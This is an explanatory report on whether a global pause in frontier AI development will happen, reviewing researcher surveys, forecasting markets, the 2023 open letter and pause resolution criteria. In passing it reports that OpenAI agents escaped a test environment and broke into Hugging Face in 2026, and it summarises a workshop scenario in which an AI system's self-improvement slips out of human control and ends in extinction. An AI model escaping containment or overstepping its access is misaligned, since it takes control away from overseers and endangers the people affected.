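# Will there be a global pause in advanced AI development? Expert and public opinion

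## What a global pause would be and how opinion about it is measured

In a global pause in AI development, all the leading countries and companies would stop building more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). The pause would last for a stated time or until stated conditions are met. No such pause has taken place. Campaigners and researchers called for one in 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down.

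Most people who have given a view doubt that a global pause in advanced AI development will happen. But few researchers have asked the question directly, and much of the evidence consists of answers to related questions about whether a pause would be good, when a given technology will arrive, or whether a particular company will hold back a particular model. A moratorium is a pause that governments set in law or treaty and enforce. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in speed without a halt, and company leaders in 2026 also call it "pacing".

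### Four events that share a name

A single company can decide to stop a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* points out that the leading firms could in theory slow down at any time. However, the prospect of their rivals carrying on deters them.

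When one government restricts a model, for instance by blocking its release, the companies under its jurisdiction have to comply. To do this, the government needs the legal power to act, staff who can judge a model, and the will to hold back an industry it may be counting on. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, said in September 2023 that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". The will has been lacking too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the view from the US Treasury as "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

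Several companies can slow down together only if each believes the others are doing so, and none can order the others to. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, where each party does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all held back. Competition law may also be an obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals, though Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown in case one became necessary. According to their statement, quoted by ACS, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". I would not put much weight on the ranking at this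 point, because a loose promise among three firms could well come sooner than a statute. A joint slowdown that outsiders can check and that includes firms in more than one country is harder to achieve than either.

A binding halt among the leading states could begin with just two governments. The United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026), so an agreement between them could cover about 90% of it. However, no higher authority could enforce that agreement. Critics of a moratorium argue that each state gains by continuing while the other stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes that argument but grants that even a moratorium that served both sides could fail without verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep the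 agreement. Each government would also first have to be able to restrain its own companies, so a treaty would require solving the problem of national restriction in at least two countries.

AP reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has ranked some agreements short of a full halt by how hard they would be for rival states to reach. He considers a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, agreed testing of models before release harder, and a "speed limit" on systems that improve themselves harder still. A full halt would require more than any of these. One expert told the broadcaster CNA for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that getting companies and countries to slow down could prove harder than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

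The Korea Times piece describes a path to a halt that starts with voluntary pledges between labs and ends with binding rules and an international enforcement body. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a hardware approach, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. For about ten years, chip makers would stop producing chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. The proponents think this could work because a few firms dominate the supply of chips.

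These distinctions matter for reading forecasts because someone can consistently give a 90% chance to a company pausing a training run next year and a 1% chance to a treaty.

### Wanting a pause and expecting one

Andrew Lensen, who teaches artificial intelligence at Victoria University of Wellington, was one of the experts quoted in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026). "I would love to see a global agreement to slow AI development happen", he wrote, "but it's really hard to see in the current geopolitical environment." His statement combines a preference, what he wants to happen, with an expectation, what he thinks will happen. He based his doubt on environmental treaties, arguing that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked because there was a clear alternative and acting cost much less, whereas governments have missed the Paris Agreement's aim on warming.

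If a pollster asked Lensen only whether he favoured an agreement, he would say yes, and a reader could easily mistake that answer for a sign that an agreement is coming. Readers could make the same mistake with the Politico poll of September 2026. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that between 45% and 51% of adults in six countries preferred a pause to further development, but those percentages don't show how many of these people think a pause will come.

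Still, what people want is related to what they expect. In a survey summarised by Tech Brew (2025), AI researchers were more likely to favour fast development if they believed in the inevitability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. People who think AGI can't be stopped may see little point in opposing it, or enthusiasts may find it easier to believe that nothing will stop it. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has worried about the first. He complained of a "disturbing defeatism" and compared talk of inevitability to persuading a country that it is bound to lose a war (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). If he is right, low expectations of a pause make one less likely.

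### Four ways of gathering opinion

The most common way to measure opinion is a survey with fixed answers, often on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" or from "very plausible" to "not at all". If the sample is good, the survey shows the range of attitudes in a known group, and pollsters can repeat it later with the same wording. But the answers can't be read as probabilities, because people may use the same words for different odds. When the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, a third of them called it "somewhat plausible" that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but one of them may have meant a 5% chance and another 40%.

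Headlines add a further distortion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted the most advanced systems slowed. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* gives a figure of more than half because it also counts those who want development stopped. Both are fair summaries, but they describe what the researchers want rather than what they expect.

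Surveys can ask what people expect to happen. For *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy specialists what they think the governance of frontier AI will look like in 2035. But answers can quickly become outdated. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of the survey in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, said that the recent incidents involving loss of control of frontier models all happened after her survey closed, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results. Some surveys are not meant as predictions. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 specialists what worried them most, and says the value of their replies lies in the risk perceptions they reveal, "not in their predictive power".

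A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely an event is to happen by a given date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) collected such forecasts from more than 2,700 researchers. Forecasts in this form can be averaged, compared, and checked once the date has passed. Some people are called superforecasters because they were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. But a number looks equally exact whether or not the forecaster knows the subject. A researcher who trains AI models, for example, may have no special insight into which agreements the US and Chinese governments will sign.

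Forecasting platforms let many people give or trade probabilities on stated questions and revise them as news comes in. Metaculus and Manifold matter most here. Because these platforms keep a running record, they are good at showing how opinion moves after an incident or a summit. However, their users are self-selected, and a question about a distant treaty may attract only a handful of them and offer little reward for being right years later. Aguirre is behind both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the debate (Filan, 2025). This need not bias the forecasts, since they come from the users.

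Expert quotations in news articles are another source of evidence. Lensen's comment reached the press through New Zealand's Science Media Centre, which gathers expert reactions to the news and publishes a policy on how it selects its experts. Such comments are the best source for the reasons behind experts' views, and a multiple-choice survey would not have recorded Lensen's comparison with the ozone treaty. But they don't show how common a view is. If seven of eight people in an article think a pause unlikely, that may reflect opinion in the field or only the reporter's choice of whom to contact.

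### What exactly a forecast is about

Every forecast question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. For the question "Will there be a global pause on frontier AI by the end of 2030?", the writers must decide whether China has to take part, whether a three-week pause counts, and whether a pause counts if one company is secretly breaking it. They must also decide who judges whether a new model is "more capable" than the last, and by what measure. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about the world could answer 2% and 20% only because they read the question differently. Strict criteria lower the probability, and under them the question may resolve as "no" even if there is a real slowdown that nobody announces.

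Conditional forecasts cause a different confusion. These are probabilities or dates that people give on the assumption that something else holds. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked researchers when machines would reach certain abilities if scientific work continued without major disruption. Answers to that question contain no estimate of how likely a disruption is. The arithmetic shows why:

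P(AGI by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040 | no pause) × P(no pause) + P(AGI by 2040 | pause) × P(pause)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60% without a pause and 10% with one (the numbers are invented). If she thinks a pause has a 5% chance, her overall forecast is 57.5%. If she thinks it has a 30% chance, her overall forecast is 45%. If a survey asks for her forecast assuming no pause, she answers 60% in both cases, so her answer doesn't show how likely she thinks a pause is.

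Doubts about a pause can also be conditional. Lensen spoke of "the current geopolitical environment", so his view might be different if that environment changed.

### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to oversee. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarifies that the letter did not seek a ban on AI research in general or on products already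 on the market.

Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed within about a week, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. By August 2026, the institute's page showed 31,810 signatures.

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of getting one. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause improbable partly because the companies did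 not trust one another to stop.

This course paper was not peer reviewed, and it acknowledges that its sample was small and biased, since everyone in it had signed a call for a pause. That bias would invalidate a study of preferences. In a study of expectations, it probably leads to an overestimate of optimism about a pause, because people who had just asked for one were more likely to expect it.

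The best-known people in the debate were no more hopeful. Musk said that June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Tegmark, who had helped lead the effort, told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it safe to discuss one. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not back the call. Hinton objected that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", and Pichai spoke of a collective action problem.

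They were right that there would be no pause. Six months later, AI development was "still charging ahead" (Axios, *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023), though the debate had deepened public unease. On the first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute (2024) itself wrote of "a pause not materializing".

Resolution criteria need to distinguish a pause from one company's decision not to train a model. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Marcus observed that the one thing the letter had really proposed to pause therefore seemed to be on pause. He guessed that OpenAI had run early tests and found the results disappointing. This did not meet the letter's own terms for a pause, because OpenAI had made no agreement with anyone, outsiders could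 not check what it was doing, and its decision bound no other company.

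## Surveys of AI researchers that assume no pause

In October 2023, seven months after the open letter, the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey received 2,778 replies, more than any previous survey of AI researchers, and its estimates of when machines will outperform people are still among the best-known expert forecasts about AI. These estimates assume that research continues without major disruption, so they don't show how likely researchers thought a pause was.

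### The condition and what it leaves out

Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Each of the 1,714 people who got this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The paper's abstract reports these results with the condition "if science continues undisrupted", and the abstract of the later journal version has the same condition.

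The condition doesn't mention a pause, so respondents may have interpreted it differently. "Major negative disruption" suggests a war or a pandemic. Respondents who favoured a pause might not have considered it negative, and others might have thought that halting frontier AI would leave most of science unaffected. But a long global pause would interrupt the research the question is about, so most respondents probably assumed there would be no such pause.

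Other instructions excluded human decisions from the forecast. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a law against using a finished system would not change the forecast date. The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, such as coding a payment site from scratch. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to, so a company holding back a system out of caution would not affect those answers.

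The survey's other question about human-level performance did not include the no-disruption condition. It asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, rather than every task, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they mention one possible reason, that respondents expected a major disruption to science. If so, the gap would be indirect evidence that researchers thought a pause or some other interruption quite likely.

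However, the other waves of the survey count against this reading. The gap was already 104 years in 2022, before the open letter, and it shrank to 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024. If researchers' expectations of a pause had caused the gap, it should have grown once people began to discuss a pause. The survey's wording is a more likely cause. Before asking about all occupations, the survey asked about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made respondents think harder about physical work.

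### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first wave, in 2016, in which 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, or by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

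AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth wave, which researchers answered in December 2024, though the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% date had become earlier again, moving from 2047 to 2042. Portfolio gives no condition for this date, but if AI Impacts kept the earlier wording, as a fair comparison with 2047 would require, then 2042 also applies only to a world without major disruption.

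These dates are best read as a record of past opinion, because the newest were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them and much had happened in the meantime. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. That poll used a much looser definition, roughly the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so its answers don't directly contradict the AI Impacts dates.

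Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 replied. The survey team thinks researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used to find participants. This gap matters here because these researchers would know most about whether their employers might stop development.

### From a conditional date to an overall one

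An invented example shows how much the condition can matter. Suppose the chance of some event by 2042 is 50% if nothing interrupts research. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a pause that prevents the event until after 2042. The event can then happen only in the other 80% of cases:

P(event by 2042) = 0.50 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.40

With a 20% chance of a pause, the overall chance of the event by 2042 is 40%. It reaches 50% later, when the conditional chance has risen to 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. This assumes that the pause lasts until then. If the chance of a pause were 2%, the overall chance by 2042 would be 49%, almost the same as the conditional 50%. Reporting the 50% as an overall forecast therefore amounts to assuming that a pause has almost no chance.

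The example also assumes that a pause is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but governments would have more reason to act if progress were fast and the danger looked close. In the extreme case, every pause would come in a future where the event would otherwise have happened by 2042. The 20% chance of a pause would then be subtracted from the 50%, leaving an overall chance of 30%. Turning the AI Impacts dates into overall forecasts therefore requires knowing both how likely a pause is and in which circumstances it would happen.

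The dates aren't precise enough to support fine corrections. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years, as much as a long pause might.

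### The speed researchers would prefer

AI Impacts did ask about slowing down, but only about respondents' preferences. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of worldwide progress in the coming five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told respondents to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." The table gives the 2023 shares from Grace and colleagues and the 2024 shares from Portfolio, which add up to only 97%.

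| Preferred speed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than now | 34.7% | 34% |
| *of which "much slower"* | 4.8% | 9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster than now | 38.4% | 34% |

The added instruction removes the most common objection to a pause, which is that China or a rival company would race ahead. Researchers who fear this can still answer "slower", because they are assuming that everyone would slow down together. This is a reasonable way to find out what people want, but even a large majority for "slower" would not show whether such an agreement is possible.

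Even on these generous terms, no majority favored slowing down. The scale had no option for a halt, so respondents who wanted one presumably chose "much slower". The share choosing that answer nearly doubled between the two waves but remained small. The majority for slowing or stopping in the 2026 Cybernews poll may reflect a shift in opinion after that summer's incidents, but that poll had a far smaller sample and asked a different question.

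Grace and colleagues also asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, ahead of less research effort or fewer advances in algorithms. This gives some support to proposals to enforce a pause by controlling chips, but it concerns how well a pause might work once in place, not whether governments would agree to one.

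### A moratorium on digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and seven professional forecasters. One question was whether a moratorium until 2040 on creating digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, would be good or bad.

Views on a moratorium were mixed but slightly favourable. Supporters argued that it would buy time to prepare and might make AI safer as a side effect. Opponents worried that it would delay building in safety measures, and that digital minds might then first appear when more was at stake. These arguments concern whether a moratorium is desirable, not whether anyone could define its scope, enforce it or bring China into it.

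The survey's forecasts of when digital minds will arrive are more informative than the AI Impacts dates in one respect, because participants named regulation among the reasons for their timelines. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2030 and 40% by 2040. These figures can include the possibility that governments step in, but they combine it with doubts about the technology and the risk that some catastrophe comes first. Someone who gives a 40% chance of digital minds by 2040 could give any chance from zero to 60% to a moratorium that prevents them until then, so the forecast reveals very little about how likely respondents think a moratorium is.

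For many of the survey's later questions, Caviola and Saad told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created no later than 2040, because they wanted to know what would happen afterwards. The participants' forecasts of public attitudes and political conflict therefore apply only to a world in which no moratorium lasts until 2040.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Such people may have thought more than most about a moratorium and may be readier to support one. A ban on digital minds also differs from a global pause on frontier AI. Companies might accept the ban more easily if they could keep building capable systems that lack subjective experience, though there is no agreed test for whether a system has it.

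### When the condition goes missing

Headlines rarely mention the conditions attached to a forecast. Portfolio's article says the expected date, 2042, matters because it determines how much time society, regulators and developers have to solve the safety problems. This treats the date as one that regulators can't change. But if it holds only for undisrupted research, they could change it by disrupting the research, for example through a global pause. A reader who doesn't know about the condition may conclude that researchers have considered a pause and dismissed it.

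The 50% date moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, the year in which the open letter failed to bring about a pause. If respondents followed the instruction, their views on a pause did not affect either date, so the change is not evidence that researchers had given up hope of one.

It can also be unclear whether a forecast has a condition at all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as saying that the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, would happen in 2027 after all. The group's timelines update that month, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references, has almost the same words in its title. The quotation and the title are compatible with a forecast that assumes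 progress as fast as technically feasible and so leaves out any decision to slow down. They are also compatible with an overall forecast, in which case Kokotajlo must think a pause before then is unlikely.

The condition matters just as much for estimates of risk. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That conditional estimate is a reason to slow down, but a headline that gave only the 70% would suggest that Williams expects no slowdown.

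Readers can make the opposite mistake with risk estimates that have no such condition. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, without telling respondents to assume uninterrupted research. The median answer was 5% in 2023, and Portfolio reports 10% for 2024. A researcher could give a low figure because they expect governments to step in before things get dangerous. One reader made this point in a comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, arguing that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for a ban or serious curbs. Citing those forecasts as evidence that curbs are unnecessary would then be a mistake. The survey did not ask for separate estimates with and without a pause, so we don't know how many researchers reasoned this way.

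## Forecasting platforms on company pauses and an international moratorium

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers to assume that nothing would interrupt their work, whereas forecasting platforms ask people how likely a pause is. Forecasters have mostly given low probabilities, but these depend heavily on what counts as a pause, and some come from fewer than ten people.

### The 2023 workshop

In the spring of 2023, weeks after the open letter, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on which policies would most reduce existential risk from AI. The participants were about 20 people, a mix of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their accuracy, and specialists in AI or AI policy from several organisations.

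The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differ in how fast AI advances and in whether labs and countries cooperate:

- In "The Pause Perdures", no system is much more capable than GPT-4, although people could build one. Society has chosen a limit and enforces it through norms, laws and institutions.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international non-governmental organisation controls the only system that is arguably superintelligent, and a global agreement prevents anyone from building a rival.
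- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems, and people hand over more and more decisions to them. By 2030 the human population is falling sharply, though few people know it.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", one company secretly uses an AI system to speed up its own improvement, people lose control of the process, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Of the four scenarios, only the two with a global limit leave people in charge, and the others end in disaster. This is unsurprising, since a campaigning organisation helped design the workshop, but the participants were still not hopeful about cooperation.

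Organisers and specialists listed the developments that would push the world towards each scenario, ranked them, and wrote forecasting questions about the top twenty or so. Small teams, each with at least one Pro Forecaster, then gave probabilities. Most questions were conditional. For some, teams estimated how likely a policy was if a certain event came first, and for others, how likely a dangerous outcome was with and without a policy. For example, participants raised their estimate of the chance of US limits on computing power for training by 2025 from 10% to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. The bar for such a catastrophe was low, since a disaster counted if it led a head of state, minister or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to voice concern in public. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%.

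Forecasters gave a 50% chance that three of the largest labs would jointly commit, before 2027, to constrain the development or deployment of AI capabilities. Metaculus describes this forecast as somewhat pessimistic. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, were each given about a 25% chance of publicly opposing AI racing by 2025. The chance was 8.5% for the American president and 5% for the Chinese president.

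Participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring them to be open with each other about large training runs. Such a treaty wouldn't stop either country from training, so they would presumably have given a binding halt a lower chance.

These figures are medians, and on average only five or six people answered each question, so one person changing their mind could move a result noticeably. Metaculus rates the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate.

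"The Pause Perdures", by a group whose task was to imagine a lasting pause, also tells a story of how one might come about. In 2026, terrorists use a model of roughly GPT-5's level to blackmail politicians in five countries with a mixture of real and faked material. The publicity brings governments together, and the United States leads them towards a treaty banning training runs of more than about 10²⁸ calculations. China resists at first but joins because it would otherwise lose access to AI chips. The story assumes that China is at least five years behind, and that only three corporate groups and the US government can build models at GPT-5's level. The group thought a lasting pause would require both these conditions and a disaster.

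### One company's pause and three companies' promise

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024) opened in March 2024. By mid-2025, the combined forecast of 85 people was 2.5%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 1% to 5%. According to the criteria in Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, at least one of the three companies had to announce before 1 January 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, and cite safety reasons. The pause could be of any length.

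By November 2025, the Metaculus forecast for a pause had fallen to 0.1%, the lowest figure the site accepts. In December 2024, Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, had opened a market that would pay out on a much wider range of pauses and close as soon as one occurred. It was still open in June 2026, which suggests that no such pause had occurred. An earlier Metaculus question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether three companies would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. It resolved as "no" for all three.

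The approaching deadline would explain most of the fall in the forecast, even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic about a pause. In October 2024, with a little over 14 months to go, Metaculus forecasters gave a pause a 5% chance. If the monthly chance had stayed the same, the forecast would have dropped to a little over 2% by mid-2025; it was 2.5%.

Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether at least three frontier labs would commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Manifold's question of the same name lists the labs that qualified in April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Other labs could qualify by training with much more computing power. The Metaculus question opened in May 2023, and by mid-2025 the combined forecast of 58 people was 10%. The forecast had fallen to 0.5% by November 2025,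 and the question resolved as "no".

Metaculus also asked 15 people when AGI would arrive if the three labs made their promise and if they didn't. Their combined forecasts were May 2030 with the promise and April 2028 without it. This gap of about two years doesn't show that the promise would delay AGI, since labs might be more willing to make it if progress were already slow.

### How much a correct "no" is worth

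A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. For a forecast of 2.5% and an answer of "no", the score is:

(0.025 − 0)² = 0.000625

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If a company had announced a pause, the 2.5% forecast would have scored about 0.95, close to the worst possible result.

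The near-perfect score of 0.000625 is weak evidence that 2.5% was the right number. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, also very good, and a forecast of zero would have scored best. If the true chance was 10%, someone who said 2.5% would still get the near-perfect score nine times out of ten. Over many such questions, their average score would be about 0.096, compared with 0.090 for someone who said 10%. Detecting a difference that small would take a long series of similar questions.

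Metaculus has its own scoring system, which can also give high scores for easy predictions. On Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), forecasters earned 98.2 out of a possible 100 points for the part that ended in 2025 by giving a very low chance to a treaty that nobody expected within a year.

### Whether the pauses of 2026 would have counted

OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported a training pause at Anthropic. Both pauses came months after the Metaculus question's deadline. The same OpenAI announcement a year earlier would have met most of the criteria, since it was public and cited safety, and the question accepted a pause of any length.

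The question required a pause on "all training runs above a certain size". A company that pauses "some model work" may carry on with other runs just as large, so on the ordinary reading the August pause would not have qualified. A halt to all training of a company's most capable models would come closer, but someone would still have to decide whether "most capable" meant "largest". The criteria don't specify the size, which gives a lenient judge some discretion.

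Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* defines a pause far more broadly. Traders who bet on a pause win if OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI has paused development or training "on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. OpenAI's August pause seems to fit, provided *The New York Times*, which Kalshi uses to verify the outcome, reported it as one. Traders had thought such a pause unlikely. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* (2026) recorded a price of 10% on 3 June.

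Terms this broad might also cover routine caution. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* quotes a Kalshi user who found the question "so weird" because companies often pause development or delay models over safety concerns. But Kalshi kept the market open for at least 17 months, so it evidently did not treat ordinary delays as a pause. Traders therefore had to predict what a newspaper would report as well as what the labs would do.

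Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25% in May 2026. Even a delayed product release would count, but only from a company with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to go public that August, so strictly speaking neither had a market capitalisation, and they would have had to qualify by revenue. Another Manifold question requires a pause of at least a month, so a shorter pause could count for the first question but not the second.

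The July 2026 statement by AI company employees would probably not have met the terms of the joint-statement question. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, but the question required three labs. The statement was also a request to the US government, whereas the question required the labs to commit to constraining their AI.

### A moratorium before 2034

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* comes closest to asking about a global pause. In March 2026 its traders put the chance of a moratorium before 1 January 2034 at 23%. A "yes" requires four things:

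1. Governments must ban or pause the training of frontier systems beyond a set threshold, or limit computing power or capabilities strictly enough to prevent AGI.
2. The rule must cover general frontier systems. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count.
3. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt it, or a smaller coalition adopts it and commits to enforcing it against everyone else. The coalition would have to use pressure such as sanctions and credibly threaten stronger measures, possibly including cyber or military action.
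4. Enforcement must be real, for example through chip controls, inspections or penalties.

These terms are strict about enforcement but set no minimum length. The threshold could also be well above anything companies are currently training, in which case nobody would have to stop work when the moratorium began. Under the coalition option, the answer could be "yes" while China was still building frontier AI. The 23% therefore includes some outcomes that would not be a global pause.

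A chance of 23% over nearly eight years sounds high beside the 2.5% for a company pause, but the two periods are very different. About 7.8 years remained until the deadline. If the chance of a moratorium is the same in every year, and we call it *h*, the chance of getting through all 7.8 years without one is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself 7.8 times:

(1 − *h*)^7.8 = 0.77, so *h* = 1 − 0.77^(1/7.8) ≈ 0.033

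That 23% chance works out to about 3.3% a year. In June 2026, 110 Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty before 2030 to limit AGI, or about 1.4% a year. In February 2025, Manifold traders gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in force on 1 January 2028, or about 1.8% a year. Because the forecasts cover different periods, the yearly chances differ less than the headline figures of 5% and 23%.

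However, a constant yearly chance is a simplification, because a treaty takes time to negotiate and a serious accident could suddenly make one more likely. If a moratorium were impossible for the first three years, the 23% would require a chance of about 5.3% in each later year.

### Treaties that stop short of a halt

Forecasters have considered weaker agreements much more likely. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covered any such treaty signed by both the United States and China, including one that only monitored development. In December 2024, its forecasters put the chance at 58% by 2035 and 70% by 2040.

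Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gives later figures for this question, as well as the chance that both countries will be party to a treaty. Being party to a treaty is a stricter test than signing one, because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it. The table shows these forecasts alongside the one for a treaty limiting AGI.

| What the United States and China would do by 2030 | Chance | Date of forecast |
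|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 35% | December 2024 |
| Sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 26% | August 2025 |
| Be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 16% | August 2025 |
| Sign a treaty limiting AGI | 5% | June 2026 |

The forecast for a signed treaty fell by nine percentage points in eight months. The shorter time left before the deadline explains only about four of those points, so forecasters had probably also become more doubtful. All these figures predate company leaders' September 2026 calls for a slowdown, so they can't reflect any effect of those calls.

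### Thin markets, self-selected forecasters and distant deadlines

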